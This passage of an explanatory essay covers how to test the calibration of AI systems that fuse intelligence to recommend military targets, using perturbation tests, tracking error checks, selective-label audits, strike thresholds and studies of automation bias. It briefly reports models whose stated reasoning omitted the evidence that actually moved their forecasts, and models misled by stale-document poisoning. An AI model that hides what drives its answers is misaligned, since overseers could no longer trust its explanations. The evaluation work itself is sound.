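The weighted average here is 0.1 × (−36) + 0.9 × 4 = 0 percentage points. When conflicts are rarer, slight underconfidence on the other cases can offset greater overconfidence on the conflicts, so the average hides it.

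The overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If half the cases in a crisis involve conflict, the same system will be right only 74% of the time when it states 90%. A tester should report the separate figures of 94% and 54%, because they would still apply if the cases within each group stayed similar.

### Which groups to report separately

A useful way to split the record is by any feature that is known before the outcome, affects accuracy at a given stated confidence, and may be more common in use than in the test. Three features of the evidence qualify:

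- conflict, measured by how far apart the probabilities would be if each source were used alone
- dependence, measured by how many separate origins the reports have
- age, measured from the last time somebody used fresh evidence, not from the last review

These groups overlap, since a case can have both old and conflicting evidence. Calibration within every group, including overlapping ones, is called multicalibration. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models.

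Weighting each group's error by the group's size can hide the problem again. In the example, the conflicting cases contribute 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 and the agreeing cases contribute 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, so the two groups look equally bad. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the calibration error of the worst group, which would be 0.36 in this example.

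With 100 conflicting cases, the 95% margin of error around 54% is about 10 points either way, which is narrow enough to rule out 90%. Splitting the record in two on each of the three features gives eight combinations, so getting 100 cases in each would take at least 800.

The tester may also overlook a group that matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for such groups by training a network to place cases with similar calibration errors close together. They simulated three hidden groups, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. The ordinary reliability diagram showed nearly perfect calibration, but the method's estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors. Across 12 language models and four benchmarks, they found pronounced hidden groups in some model-benchmark combinations and a mostly uniform bias in others.

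### Changing one thing at a time

A record of outcomes shows how often a system is wrong but not why. To find the cause, a tester can change one feature of a case and compare the answers before and after. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) took this idea from software testing and applied it to programs that process language. In an invariance test, the answer should stay the same after the change. In a directional test, it should shift in a specified direction. Neither test requires knowing whether the original answer was right.

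If the likelihood ratios are known, the tester can also calculate how far the answer should move. Take the building from the first example, with a prior of 20%, an image worth a factor of 6, a call worth 4 and an old "school" entry worth 1/3. The odds are 2 to 1 that it is military, or 67%. Six changes then have known effects:

| Change | Correct response | Wrong response and likely fault |
|---|---|---|
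| Copy the report of the call | Stays at 67% | Rises to 89%: double counting |
| Add an independent informant with a likelihood ratio of 3 | Rises to 86% | Stays at 67%: new evidence treated as repetition |
| Reverse the database entry from "school" to "military" | Rises to 98% | Stays at 67%: database ignored |
| Remove the call | Falls to 33% | Stays at 67%: call never used |
| Make a current "school" entry old | Rises from 25% to 67% | Stays at 25%: age ignored |
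| Add the hypothesis that the army left last month, as probable as "civilian" | Falls to 50%, with "military" still twice as probable as "civilian" | Odds between the old hypotheses change: answer depends on how the list is written |

If every building were listed as either military or civilian, 70% of military buildings and 10% of civilian ones would have a "military" entry, so the reversed entry has a likelihood ratio of 7. A system that stored a single reliability figure for the database might instead use 3, the inverse of 1/3, and state a probability of 95%.

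Testers should measure these changes in log-odds, because the same evidence changes a probability less when that probability is already near 0% or 100%. The informant's evidence raises a probability of 67% to 86%, but would raise 98% only to 99%.

The copying and corroboration tests should be run together, because a system that ignores every later report would pass the copying test but fail the corroboration test. Shao and colleagues ran a combined version on 240 simulated cases, replacing one report with a copy, a paraphrase or a new report from the same source. Only the new report should have added any evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol shifted their estimates by the correct amount for a new report, while Claude Haiku 5.5 shifted its estimates 1.2 to 2.8 times as far as it should have. Both tests have to give the system each report's provenance because of the impossibility theorem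 described earlier.

Adding a copy also makes the prompt longer, which can itself change the answer. Metales and colleagues checked for this by mixing three copies with seven unrelated reports. Two of the three models they describe accepted false claims about as often as they did with the copies alone, but Llama 3.2's acceptance rate for false claims fell from 71% to 40%. The tester should also check for overcorrection. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rejected every claim when a note said its copies came from one source.

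*When Knowledge Changes* (2026) altered the documents available to retrieval systems and found that inserting contradictory content caused the most failures, up to 27.6% on one dataset. In one case, the system repeated its old answer about a yoga studio's new classes although the retrieved text now contradicted it. Whether this is a fault depends on which statement deserved more trust, so it helps to set each source's reliability and calculate the right answer before the test.

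The tester can also change how reliable a source appears without changing what it reports. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) swapped "high trust" and "low trust" labels on the evidence for real claims. Confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the swap also changed the verdict in 4% to 23% of confident cases for Qwen3 models, and in up to 50% for a model trained specifically for fact-checking.

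Su and colleagues hold that labels should never change a verdict. That is too strict when sources contradict each other, because the answer should then depend on which source is more reliable. A switch from "supported" to "refuted" is harder to justify when every source has become less trustworthy, since weaker evidence should only move the answer back towards the prior. Such switches did happen, so a test should record the verdict and the confidence separately.

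**Removing a source.** *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed one news article at a time from forecasting questions. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of them the model's written reasoning did not change beyond normal variation. Reading a system's explanation therefore can't replace removing evidence and measuring the effect. Removing some evidence should raise confidence. For example, removing the "school" entry would raise it from 67% to 86%.

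**Making a source stale.** *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 50 official rules and recommendations that later changed, and tested models on the same old document with a question dated before or after the change. The question's date alone had little effect on the answers. If the prompt also stated when the old evidence stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. In a separate test of a newer model, GPT-5.5, adding one outdated document changed 74 of the 83 medical answers that the model had got right without it.

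Evidence about a building becomes less reliable gradually rather than expiring on a fixed date, so confidence should change only partially, by an amount that depends on how often buildings change use. A second version of the test should update only the date of the last review. If the reviewer only reread the old record, confidence should not change.

**Adding a hypothesis.** In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option on a list. In cases where the right answer and its strongest rival were both plausible, they measured how adding one option changed the odds between them. Even an irrelevant option that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically changed those odds by a factor of about 1.2, which would turn 67% into 71% or 62%. When options from unrelated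 subjects brought the list to 255, the typical change was a factor of 2.8.

Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed the effect, but the model then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. The correct result is different for a reworded duplicate, because it adds no new possibility. It should share the probability of the option it repeats and leave the other probabilities unchanged. Jev came close to this. When a paraphrase of the right answer's rival appeared, the right answer's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%.

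Jev also gave different answers to identical requests, and this random variation was almost as large as the effect of an irrelevant option. Testers should therefore run the unchanged case several times and subtract the random variation before attributing a difference in answers to the change.

Planted errors should also be believable. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models adopt a false report more often when it matches a wrong answer that was already plausible to them. A false report calling the building a lighthouse would therefore be a much easier test than one calling it a naval facility.

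### What to compare the system with

A score is difficult to interpret unless the tester knows how hard the cases were, so the tester should run at least three simple methods on the same evidence. The best single source shows whether fusion adds anything, but the tester must choose it using separate cases so that it isn't picked for a lucky score on the test cases. Naive fusion shows how well the system would do if it ignored dependence between sources, and conservative fusion shows how well it could do if it treated dependence cautiously. The conservative method can be covariance intersection for positions, or a rule that counts each source once for reports of known origin. *LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method that groups dependent evidence before applying Bayes' rule, suggests a tougher fourth comparison.

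The expected Brier scores for the simulated cases of Shao and colleagues, with three reports from each of two sources, show why all three are necessary:

| Method | All six reports independent | Each source's reports are copies |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Naive fusion | 0.133 | 0.207 |
| Counting each source once | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Exact posterior | 0.133 | 0.178 |

Naive fusion does worse than using just one of the six reports when they are copies, but counting each source once loses most of the benefit of fusion when the reports are independent. Even a perfect system scores worse with copies, because the evidence is weaker, so a rise from 0.133 to 0.178 is not a fault. A test with only one kind of case would make either naive or cautious fusion look ideal.

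### How tracking engineers detect overconfidence

Engineers who track vehicles and aircraft check stated uncertainty with the normalised estimation error squared, or NEES:

NEES = (x − x̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̂)

Here x is the true state, such as a position and velocity, x̂ is the estimate and P is the covariance matrix the tracker states. For a single quantity, the NEES is the squared error divided by the stated variance. If the stated covariance is correct, the expected NEES equals n, the number of quantities estimated. Writing e for the error, this is because

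E(eᵀP⁻¹e) = trace(P⁻¹ · E(eeᵀ)) = trace(P⁻¹P) = n

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A tracker that estimates position and velocity on a map has four quantities, so its NEES should average 4.

One run proves little, so engineers simulate many runs with a known truth and average the results. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) explains that for N runs and n estimated quantities, N times the average follows a chi-square distribution with nN degrees of freedom if the errors are Gaussian and the tracker's assumptions hold. With 50 runs and four quantities, the average should fall between 3.25 and 4.82 in 95% of tests. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) classifies a tracker as overconfident if its average is above such a range and underconfident if below.

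The radar stations that passed old estimates back and forth would fail this test badly. After ten messages, the stated variance was 1/36 of a square metre and the actual mean squared error was 2.11, so the NEES would average 76 instead of 1. A conservative fusion method should usually average below n, because it overstates variance to guard against unknown dependence. For the two cameras with independent errors, covariance intersection stated twice the actual variance on each axis, which gives an average of 1 instead of 2. A tester should therefore reject a conservative method only if its average is too high.

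The NEES has the same limitations as a calibration figure. A tracker with large errors passes if its reported uncertainty is equally large, and an average over a whole journey can hide overconfidence at a single turn. Testers should also report the size of the errors and give separate averages for moments when the sensors disagree.

Outside simulations, the true position is often unknown. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes a substitute test that compares each new measurement with the tracker's prediction. This test fails when measurements share an error. Suppose nine analysts measure a runway on the same distorted photograph, with a shared error variance of 3 and individual error variances of 7. Naive fusion gives a variance of 1.11 for their average, but the actual variance is 3.78. If the true position were known, the normalized estimation error squared (NEES) would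 average 3.4 instead of 1, revealing the overconfidence. But if a tenth analyst measures the same photograph, the shared distortion cancels when that measurement is compared with the average. The squared gap then averages only 0.7 times what naive fusion predicts, so the substitute test indicates underconfidence even though the system is overconfident.

### Calibration as the evidence changes

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, October 2026) combines the perturbation tests, which check whether confidence moves correctly, with a reliability diagram, which checks whether confidence matches accuracy on average. The combination is called evidence-state calibration. An evidence state is a question plus the evidence the model has received so far. The researchers create several states for each question by showing the model different parts of the evidence. They then have the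 model answer the question ten times in each state to estimate its success rate there.

They require confidence to be calibrated across all the states, and to change by as much as the success rate does when the evidence for a question changes. A model can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. If it succeeds 90% of the time with an X-ray and 50% without it, stating 70% in both states is right on average but useless for deciding whether to order the X-ray.

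Li and colleagues prove that the mean squared error between confidence c and success rate p splits accordingly. For a question with m states it is

(average c − average p)² + (1/2m²) · Σ (change in c − change in p)²

where the sum covers every ordered pair of states. In the X-ray example, the first term is zero and the second is (0.4² + 0.4²)/8 = 0.04.

They then trained four language models to predict their own success before answering, using two sets of medical cases and a set of questions that require three linked facts. The training lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the same models' untrained confidence, and by 5% to 28% compared with a standard recalibration. On the three-fact questions, Qwen3.5-9B almost never succeeded without the last fact. When it had only the first two, it answered correctly 6% of the time, but its untrained confidence was 71%. Training lowered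 its confidence to 16%.

Confidence still often changed by the wrong amount. For the trained models, the average gap between the change in confidence and the change in success rate was 18 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Some of that gap is noise, because each success rate comes from only ten answers.

This method needs adjusting before it can test fusion. Li and colleagues removed evidence but did not add copies or contradictions. They also measured success on individual questions, which is misleading when good evidence happens to support the wrong answer. Suppose a building is civilian but the intercepted call suggests it is military. Adding the call makes a correct answer less likely, yet a sound system should become more confident that the building is military. The tester should therefore compare confidence with the success rate across many cases with the same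 kind of evidence.

### Do results from simulations carry over?

Calibration did not transfer well even between two sets of medical cases. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on real hospital admissions, where it usually succeeded, it was overconfident on medical exam cases, where it succeeded half the time. Training on the exam cases made it underconfident on the hospital admissions, where its Brier score worsened from 0.124 without training to 0.167. In both directions, though, training improved its ranking of states by how likely it was to succeed. A tester can therefore expect a system's ranking of cases to transfer better than its stated percentages.

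Simulated reports differ from real ones in a more basic way if the system is told exactly how reliable they are and how they depend on each other. A system that fails such a test is weighing the evidence incorrectly, since it had the information it needed. Passing shows only that it can do the calculation, and wrong inputs could still make it overconfident. If two independent sources that agree are each right 80% of the time but the system assumes 90%, it will state a probability of 98.8% when the correct one is 94.1%, and it will be wrong almost five times as often as its stated probability implies.

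A harder simulation can hide the sources' reliabilities and still have an exact answer. The tester draws each source's reliability at random and gives the system only a record of the source's past reports. If all reliabilities were equally likely beforehand and a source was right in nine of its ten past reports, its next report deserves 83% confidence when the prior odds are even. A system that gives 90% has relied too heavily on a short record. The tester can hide the dependence between sources in the same way and supply a record of when two sources were wrong together.

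Partly realistic test sets could add the messy wording and natural mistakes that simulations lack. One design would use buildings whose past use is now well established. Several analysts would write reports from archived images and intercepts, with some working separately from the same image. The tester would know where every report came from and could measure how often the analysts made the same mistake. The tester could then apply the six changes to the reports. The analysts' errors would be real, but the tester would still choose how much evidence they shared.

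Such a set has its own biases. A language model may have memorized the answer from its training data, and buildings whose use is easy to establish later may have been easier to judge at the time. Ahmed and colleagues, using official documents, and Su and colleagues, using real claims, have already combined genuine text with controlled changes, but their material covers public facts that nobody was trying to hide.

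When the true answers are known but the exact posterior is not, Shao and colleagues propose running two versions of a system on the same cases and comparing their Brier scores. The average difference estimates the improvement in accuracy, but random variation in the outcomes makes the estimate noisy. Suppose the correct probability is always 70%, and one version outputs 70% while the other outputs 80%. The expected difference in Brier score is only 0.01, and about 340 cases would be needed to make that difference twice its standard error. In a simulation with exact posteriors, a single case would reveal the ten-point gap. The comparison applies only to the versions tested, so Shao and colleagues recommend repeating it whenever the model or the prompt changes.

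## What can be measured when the truth is seldom learned?

Testers know every right answer in a simulation, but in operations investigators have to find out afterwards whether a building really was military. They mostly do so for buildings that the military struck or assessments that someone acted on.

Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determines which ones are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would miss trial only if it releases them. Medicine has an older version of the problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. A diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if doctors send only some patients for the definitive examination.

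### How a record can flatter the system

Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 buildings a 90% probability of being military. Officers approve strikes on 600 and reject the other 400.

| | Buildings | Actually military | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 570 | 95% |
| Rejected | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 810 | 81% |

The system is overconfident by nine points, but investigators who learn the truth only about the approved buildings will find 95% accuracy and conclude that it is underconfident. The 95% reflects the officers' skill at spotting weak cases as well as the system's accuracy. A commander who dropped the review because of this record would see the error rate rise from 5% to 19%.

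The labels can also be wrong. As with the accuracy check on Lavender, assessors who start from the file that listed a building as military may repeat its errors, so the judgment being tested can influence the label used to score it.

In the set-up of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the system's score determines which outcomes anyone observes. Nobody follows up a case that scores below the threshold, so the record contains no missed targets, however many there were. If engineers retrain the system on only the accepted cases, the new version inherits this gap and also determines which outcomes they see next.

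### What partly repairs the record

Anywhere from none to all of the 400 rejected buildings could be military, so without any assumptions, the record only narrows the overall share to between 57% and 97%. The system's 90% is inside that range, so investigators can't tell whether it is overconfident or underconfident. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that selective labels do not determine a model's average error without further assumptions.

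Officers may act on information that nobody recorded. One might reject a building because a colleague once drove past it and saw children. Rejected cases may then turn out differently from approved cases with the same recorded features, contrary to a common assumption. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats such unrecorded information as the central difficulty. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete. For example, if officers reject every building beside a hospital, there are no outcomes for such buildings to extrapolate from. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' decisions in place of missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. This helps if the experts are right,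 but a mistake they all make would become a label.

Random audits need fewer assumptions. Suppose investigators pick 100 of the 400 rejected buildings at random and establish what each one is through surveillance or later access, without any need for a strike. If 60 are military, the estimated military share of all 1,000 buildings is 81%, give or take about three points, which rules out 90%. But if 20 of the 100 cannot be identified, that alone leaves an eight-point range in the overall figure. Finding missed targets would also require auditing buildings with low scores.

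When no investigation can settle a case, fresh analysts can judge it without seeing the system's output or the original decision. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses a similar method for patients whose recovery nobody can observe because of an earlier treatment decision. Experts estimate what would have happened, and the researchers score these patients separately from those with known outcomes.

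If the reviewers' own error rates are known, a tester can correct for them:

true share = (share that reviewers call military − f) / (1 − f − m)

Here f is the fraction of civilian buildings that reviewers call military, and m is the fraction of military buildings that they call civilian. If both are 10% and the reviewers call 58 of 100 buildings military, the corrected count is 60. But the error rates have to come from buildings whose use is known, and those may be easier to judge. Blind reviewers who look at the same outdated image as the system will repeat its mistake.

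### How many checked cases a claim needs

Even a perfect audit supports only a limited claim. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate still compatible with a clean record:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A clean record of 300 cases therefore supports a claim of 99% accuracy with 95% confidence. A single error raises the requirement by more than half:

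| Accuracy claimed | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 60 | about 95 |
| 99% | about 300 | about 475 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,750 |

A system that is 99% accurate has only a 5% chance of handling 300 cases without an error. One that is 99.9% accurate has a 74% chance, so a system needs to be much better than 99% accurate to pass an error-free test of this size reliably.

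These numbers assume that the cases are alike and independent. If the 300 buildings come from 30 images with ten buildings each, and errors within an image have a correlation of 0.3, they count as about 81 independent cases under the earlier formula for correlated estimates. The bound on the error rate is then about 3.7% instead of 1%. If sources conflict in one case out of ten, getting 300 cases with conflict requires collecting about 3,000. A software update may change the error rate, so evaluators cannot simply add older cases to newer ones.

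### Why most flags can be wrong

Test accuracy can also mislead when real targets are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 buildings are military, and a system flags 95% of the military buildings and 5% of the civilian ones. It correctly flags 95 buildings and wrongly flags 495, so only 16% of its flags are right. In a test set with equal numbers of military and civilian buildings, 95% of the same system's flags would be right.

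A system that reported 95% confidence for each flag would be calibrated on the test set but badly overconfident in use. For 90% of its flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.11%. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a rate that low would require testing about 2,800 civilian buildings without a false alarm.

A second sensor with the same error rates would raise the figure to 78% for buildings that both sensors flag, if the sensors' errors are conditionally independent. The figure would stay at 16% if the second sensor made the same errors as the first.

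### How much confidence is enough to act?

The threshold for acting depends on what the two possible errors cost. Let W be the cost of striking a civilian building and M the cost of leaving a military one alone. If the probability of "military" is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)·W and not acting has an expected cost of p·M. Acting costs less when

p > W / (W + M)

If a wrong strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target, the probability threshold for striking is 95%. Anyone who sets a threshold implicitly chooses such a ratio, though people will disagree about what it should be, and the law of war imposes duties that apply whatever the ratio.

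Near the threshold, a small calibration error can reverse the decision. Suppose the system states 96% for each of 100 buildings, but the correct figure is 93%. With M as the unit of loss, the commander expects four wrong strikes and a total loss of 76, compared with 96 for doing nothing. Striking actually results in seven wrong strikes and a loss of 133, compared with 93 for doing nothing. A system that states 50% when the correct figure is 30% makes a much larger error, but that error changes no decision at this threshold.

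The second fault would produce the larger expected calibration error. A tester should therefore also report accuracy in a narrow band around the threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a stated probability of 96% is really 93%, the tester needs about 400 checked cases within that band.

### What speed and consistency are worth

Officers can often wait and check. Suppose a check settles the question and is half as bad as missing a target. With the errors weighted as before, checking is the best choice for any probability between 50% and 97.4%. If the delay makes checking 90% as bad as missing a target, the range shrinks to between 90% and 95.3%.

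The core of the military's case for speed is that targets can move while analysts are working. Suppose one in ten mobile missile launchers leaves its position every hour. If analysts take six hours to reach a judgment that was 95% reliable when the evidence arrived, it has only a 50% chance of being right about the launcher's position when they finish. A judgment that was 85% reliable but took six minutes has an 84% chance. The argument is much weaker for a fixed building such as the school in Minab.

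AI also saves a lot of labour. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which a US Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. Even ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for urgent policy attention to autonomous targeting, accepts that AI processes information at a scale and speed no human team can match. Staff freed from routine work could spend their time on cases where sources conflict, unless commanders use the extra capacity to produce more targets.

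A fixed formula is also more consistent than officers, who differ from one another and get tired. It treats identical evidence identically, so engineers can correct an error everywhere once they find it, but until then the formula repeats the error in every similar case. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a last-moment human override is the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information is incomplete. If so, a system's stated confidence has to be right before an officer sees it, and testers have to measure how much the officer's review adds.

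### Measuring the officer and the system together

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice when the evidence favours following it. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews were involved in two accidents that killed three people, after an error in an automated aid and a practice of defaulting to its settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

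For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice, labelled as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct.

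The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points. Switching measures reliance, but it is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these figures alone don't show how much of the reliance was excessive.

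Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences. The researchers suggest that military training may explain the gap, but the public had taken the test three years earlier, and the cadets had volunteered.

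The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure probably overstates aversion. For cadets, it is based on 516 trials, which matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44% with AI advice). The count therefore seems to include trials in which cadets had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. The researchers note that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

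Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, although the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. The researchers interpret the increase as justified confidence. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, and the cadets could not have known that the description was uninformative, but the result shows how much harm a misleading claim about testing could do.

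*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, came closer to real targeting. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a targeting aid and found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendation reduced the aversion. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, the explanations consisted of three points of source data and narrowed the preference for human analysts.

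This is some evidence that showing provenance makes people rely on AI more, but whether they should depends on the sources. Three data points from one informant might reassure an officer as much as three independent ones. The aircraft experiments gave participants a single recommendation with no sources, so they cannot show what displaying a conflict between sources would do. A better test would use cases with known answers and vary whether the officer sees the conflict and the sources' origins. A good display should make officers approve fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting many more correct ones.

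A more accurate system can also weaken human review. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 100 recommendations and officers catch six, leaving four wrong approvals. If a better system makes only five errors, but officers trust it more and catch one error in ten, an average of 4.5 wrong approvals remain. Testing the systems without the officers would show only the drop from ten errors to five.

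### What Pentagon rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rigorous, realistic testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy and that failures are rare and limited. Relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. After the weapons enter service, the military must watch for changes that require new tests.

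The directive sets no figure for sufficient confidence and does not mention calibration, but it requires the Pentagon's research office to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that an earlier version had used the stricter word "ensure". The new wording is more realistic, because no finite test can ensure that a weapon never fails, but it would be more useful with an error rate and a number of test cases.

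A system that merges intelligence and recommends targets may fall outside the directive, because the directive covers only weapon systems. The boundary is unclear, since the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that cue or prioritise targets for an operator. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive reproduces, apply more widely and call for testing throughout a system's life, but don't specify how to do it.

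The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a similar gap. It covers AI metrics, adversarial testing and the performance of human-machine teams, though it acknowledges that the Pentagon's measures for such teams are not yet mature. It excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", and neither its summary nor its table of contents mentions calibration. Both documents therefore concentrate on machines that act, although an overconfident probability from a decision aid can also lead a person to order a strike.

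Witnesses raised this concern on 16 September 2026 at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US House of Representatives. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment.

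Researchers can test Mysyshyn's question by planting errors in exercises and measuring how many errors officers catch as the time per case shrinks. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, asked for more attention to how a system fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions. He noted that small changes in the input can greatly change the output of statistical AI, which weakens the argument from consistency. The perturbation tests described earlier can measure this sensitivity before a system enters service. An audit after a strike also needs copies of the evidence, the stated probability and the officer's display, all saved at the moment of approval, because later database updates could otherwise erase the conflict in the evidence, whether or not the officer saw it.
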